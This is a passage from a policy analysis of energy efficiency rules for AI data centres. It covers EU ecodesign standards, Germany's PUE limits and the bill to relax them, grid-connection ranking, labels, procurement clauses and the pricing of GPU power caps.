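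Any rebate above 2.7 cents, or 30% of the normal electricity cost, would therefore make useless computing profitable. If the utility counted 8-bit operations equally, the threshold would drop to about 15%.

Token counts are even easier to inflate, for example with hidden reasoning or by splitting words into more tokens. Agora avoids this because it charges for computing instead of paying for it, so padding costs the customer money. A rebate for output would need a fixed set of tasks, a minimum quality and someone to check the answers.

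### Efficiency standards

A binding efficiency standard applies whatever the price of electricity. The EU's ecodesign regulation for servers, adopted in 2019, sets minimum efficiencies for power supplies. It also limits idle power and requires a minimum amount of work per watt, but it exempts servers designed for highly parallel computing from these two requirements. The exemption probably covers most AI servers.

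The EU has no minimum efficiency standard for whole data centres yet. The Irish Times' *EU plans energy standards for data centres* (2026) reports that the European Commission will develop standards for new and existing sites, starting with an assessment due by 2027. Marasco (2026), in *EU Data centre labels and why transparency is just the start*, expects the standards to apply from 2030.

Germany already limits PUE. Under the Energy Efficiency Act of 2023, data centres that open from July 2026 must have a PUE of 1.2 or lower. The limit for older sites is 1.5 from July 2027 and 1.3 from July 2030, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026).

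The German government wants to relax these rules. Its bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (Bundesregierung, 2026), would raise the limits for older sites to 1.6 and 1.4. New sites would still have to reach 1.2 but would have four years to do so. The bill would also exempt sites with less than 500 kW of computing equipment. The current threshold is 300 kW, according to MyBusinessFuture's *EnEfG and AI Power*. Oder reports that environmental groups and the industry disagreed about the bill before a parliamentary hearing in October (*Anhörung zum Energieeffizienzgesetz*, 2026). The bill was still a plan on 23 October, when Burtscher accused the government of giving in to large technology companies (*Wie die Bundesregierung die Regulierung von Rechenzentren aushöhlt*, 2026).

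At an older site with 10 MW of computing equipment, lowering the PUE from 1.6 to 1.5 saves 1 MW, or 8.8 GWh a year. A limit at either level is useful where a landlord would otherwise delay replacing its cooling. But it doesn't apply to the people who choose chips and settings, and it can penalise them for choosing efficient ones. In the earlier example, better chips cut a site's electricity use by 17% but raised its PUE from 1.20 to 1.25, which would put a new German site over the limit.

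There is also disagreement over whether to judge a site by the PUE in its design or by its measured PUE. An earlier draft of the German bill would have used the design figure for new sites. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch (2026) objected, and the later bill requires sites to achieve 1.2 as a yearly average. Marasco, who works for a data centre company, argues that the EU's rating scheme should use the design figure, so that ratings reflect the quality of a building and not its circumstances. A well-designed hall can have a poor PUE because it is half empty, but a design figure doesn't show how well the operator runs the building. Regulators could use the design figure for permits and, after the site opens, the measured figure adjusted for how full it is.

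### Permits and grid connections

Rules could have a large effect while a developer is waiting for permits and a grid connection, because that is when it chooses a site's cooling and often its first chips. Jones Day's *Green Data Centers Pioneering Energy Efficiency and Sustainability in the EU* (2026) describes plans for an EU law that would make simpler permits and possible state aid conditional on energy and water efficiency. The German bill would require companies to assess more efficient options before deciding on investments above €100 million, and permitting authorities would have to check that they had done so. A company could still choose the least efficient option after the assessment. Neither plan ranks projects by computation per megawatt.

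A grid operator that did rank them this way would offer a strong incentive. At a shadow price of $1.00 per kWh, a megawatt of supply is worth $8.8 million a year to the data centre beyond what it pays for electricity. Applicants could cheat by promising the newest chips and installing older ones, or by quoting peak speeds in a 4-bit format. The chips in the application might also be out of date by the time the connection was ready. The grid operator would need to test the finished site on agreed tasks and take back some of the capacity if the site fell short.

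### Labels and procurement

Labels and published energy figures work only if buyers act on them. The European Commission (2026) hopes that its rating scheme will help customers buy more sustainable digital services. Evidence from household appliances suggests that some customers will use it. Sébastien Houde studied refrigerator sales in the United States and found that some buyers relied on the Energy Star label, some compared electricity costs, and others ignored both. AI customers may respond less because, unlike refrigerator buyers, they don't pay the electricity bill. The EU label also rates the data centre, so it can't help a customer choose between two models or between two companies that serve the same model.

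Energy figures for specific tasks would be more useful, because a buyer with figures like Yang and Armour's could save far more energy by changing models than by choosing a better building. Germany's bill would instead abolish data centres' existing duties to inform customers. AlgorithmWatch wants to keep these duties because they help customers use computing more efficiently.

A large buyer can go further and reward efficiency when it chooses a supplier. Suppose a government agency needs 100 million answers of 500 tokens each. On the server in the worked example, these cost about $59,000 in rent and $2,800 in electricity. If the agency compared bids as though the most efficient one were 5% cheaper, that advantage would be worth about as much to the bidder as the whole electricity bill. The reward would also go to the party that can improve efficiency, because the bidder controls the model,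 the batch size and often the hardware.

The contract would have to specify the tasks, the minimum accuracy, the response time and the measurement boundary. Otherwise, a bidder could win by offering a worse model or by counting only the energy its GPUs use. The agency should also test the service after signing, since a bidder might use an efficient set-up for the competition and a cheaper one afterwards.

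The German bill would require public buyers to consider energy efficiency in some contracts. It would also require most public bodies other than municipalities to cut their own energy use by 1.9% a year. An agency could meet part of that target by moving its servers to a cloud company, because their electricity would no longer count as the agency's, even if the move saved no energy.

### If operators are already short of power

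One objection to all these proposals is that the companies using the most electricity already have a strong reason to use it efficiently. If an operator can earn $1.08 from each kilowatt-hour it frees, a tax of a few cents won't make it try harder to save power. A badly designed rule could do harm, for example by forcing operators to slow down chips that are scarcer than power.

The objection is correct about electricity and carbon taxes at those sites. The value of a freed kilowatt-hour there depends on what the extra servers earn, not on the price of electricity. If a tax raised that price from 8 to 20 cents, the operator would make less profit, but a freed kilowatt-hour would still be worth $1.08 as long as rents stayed the same. The objection also weakens the case for PUE limits, because an operator short of power already wants to shift power from cooling to computing.

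Operators have less reason to improve efficiency where chips or customers, rather than power, limit their output, because they gain only the few cents they save on electricity. Taxes, standards and procurement clauses can still make a difference at such sites, although a tax would have to be large. Procurement clauses are also useful where power is the limit, because they reward efficient sellers with more business in either case.

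The objection also leaves out customers who rent servers. When power is short, a customer's energy savings benefit the cloud company but not the customer. The discount for a mild power cap would give the customer part of that gain. Billing electricity separately could do the same if its price reflected the shortage. The cloud company could rent out the server in the worked example for $7.42 an hour, the cost of the hardware, and charge $1.08 per kWh for electricity. At full power, the customer would still pay $21.20 an hour in total.

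| GPU cap | Hourly charge | Time for one hour's full-speed work | Cost of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, 700 W | $21.20 | 1.00 h | $21.20 |
| Mild, 582 W | $19.93 | 1.05 h | $20.97 |
| Strong, 401 W | $17.97 | 1.24 h | $22.28 |

The renter would choose the mild cap, which is also the best of the three for the operator if the operator has to buy more servers to use the freed power. The saving is only 1%, so many customers might not bother. The price would also need frequent updates. If GPU rents fell by 35%, a freed kilowatt-hour would be worth $0.50 instead of $1.08, and a customer on a four-year contract at the old price would still be slowing its chips to save power that was no longer so scarce.
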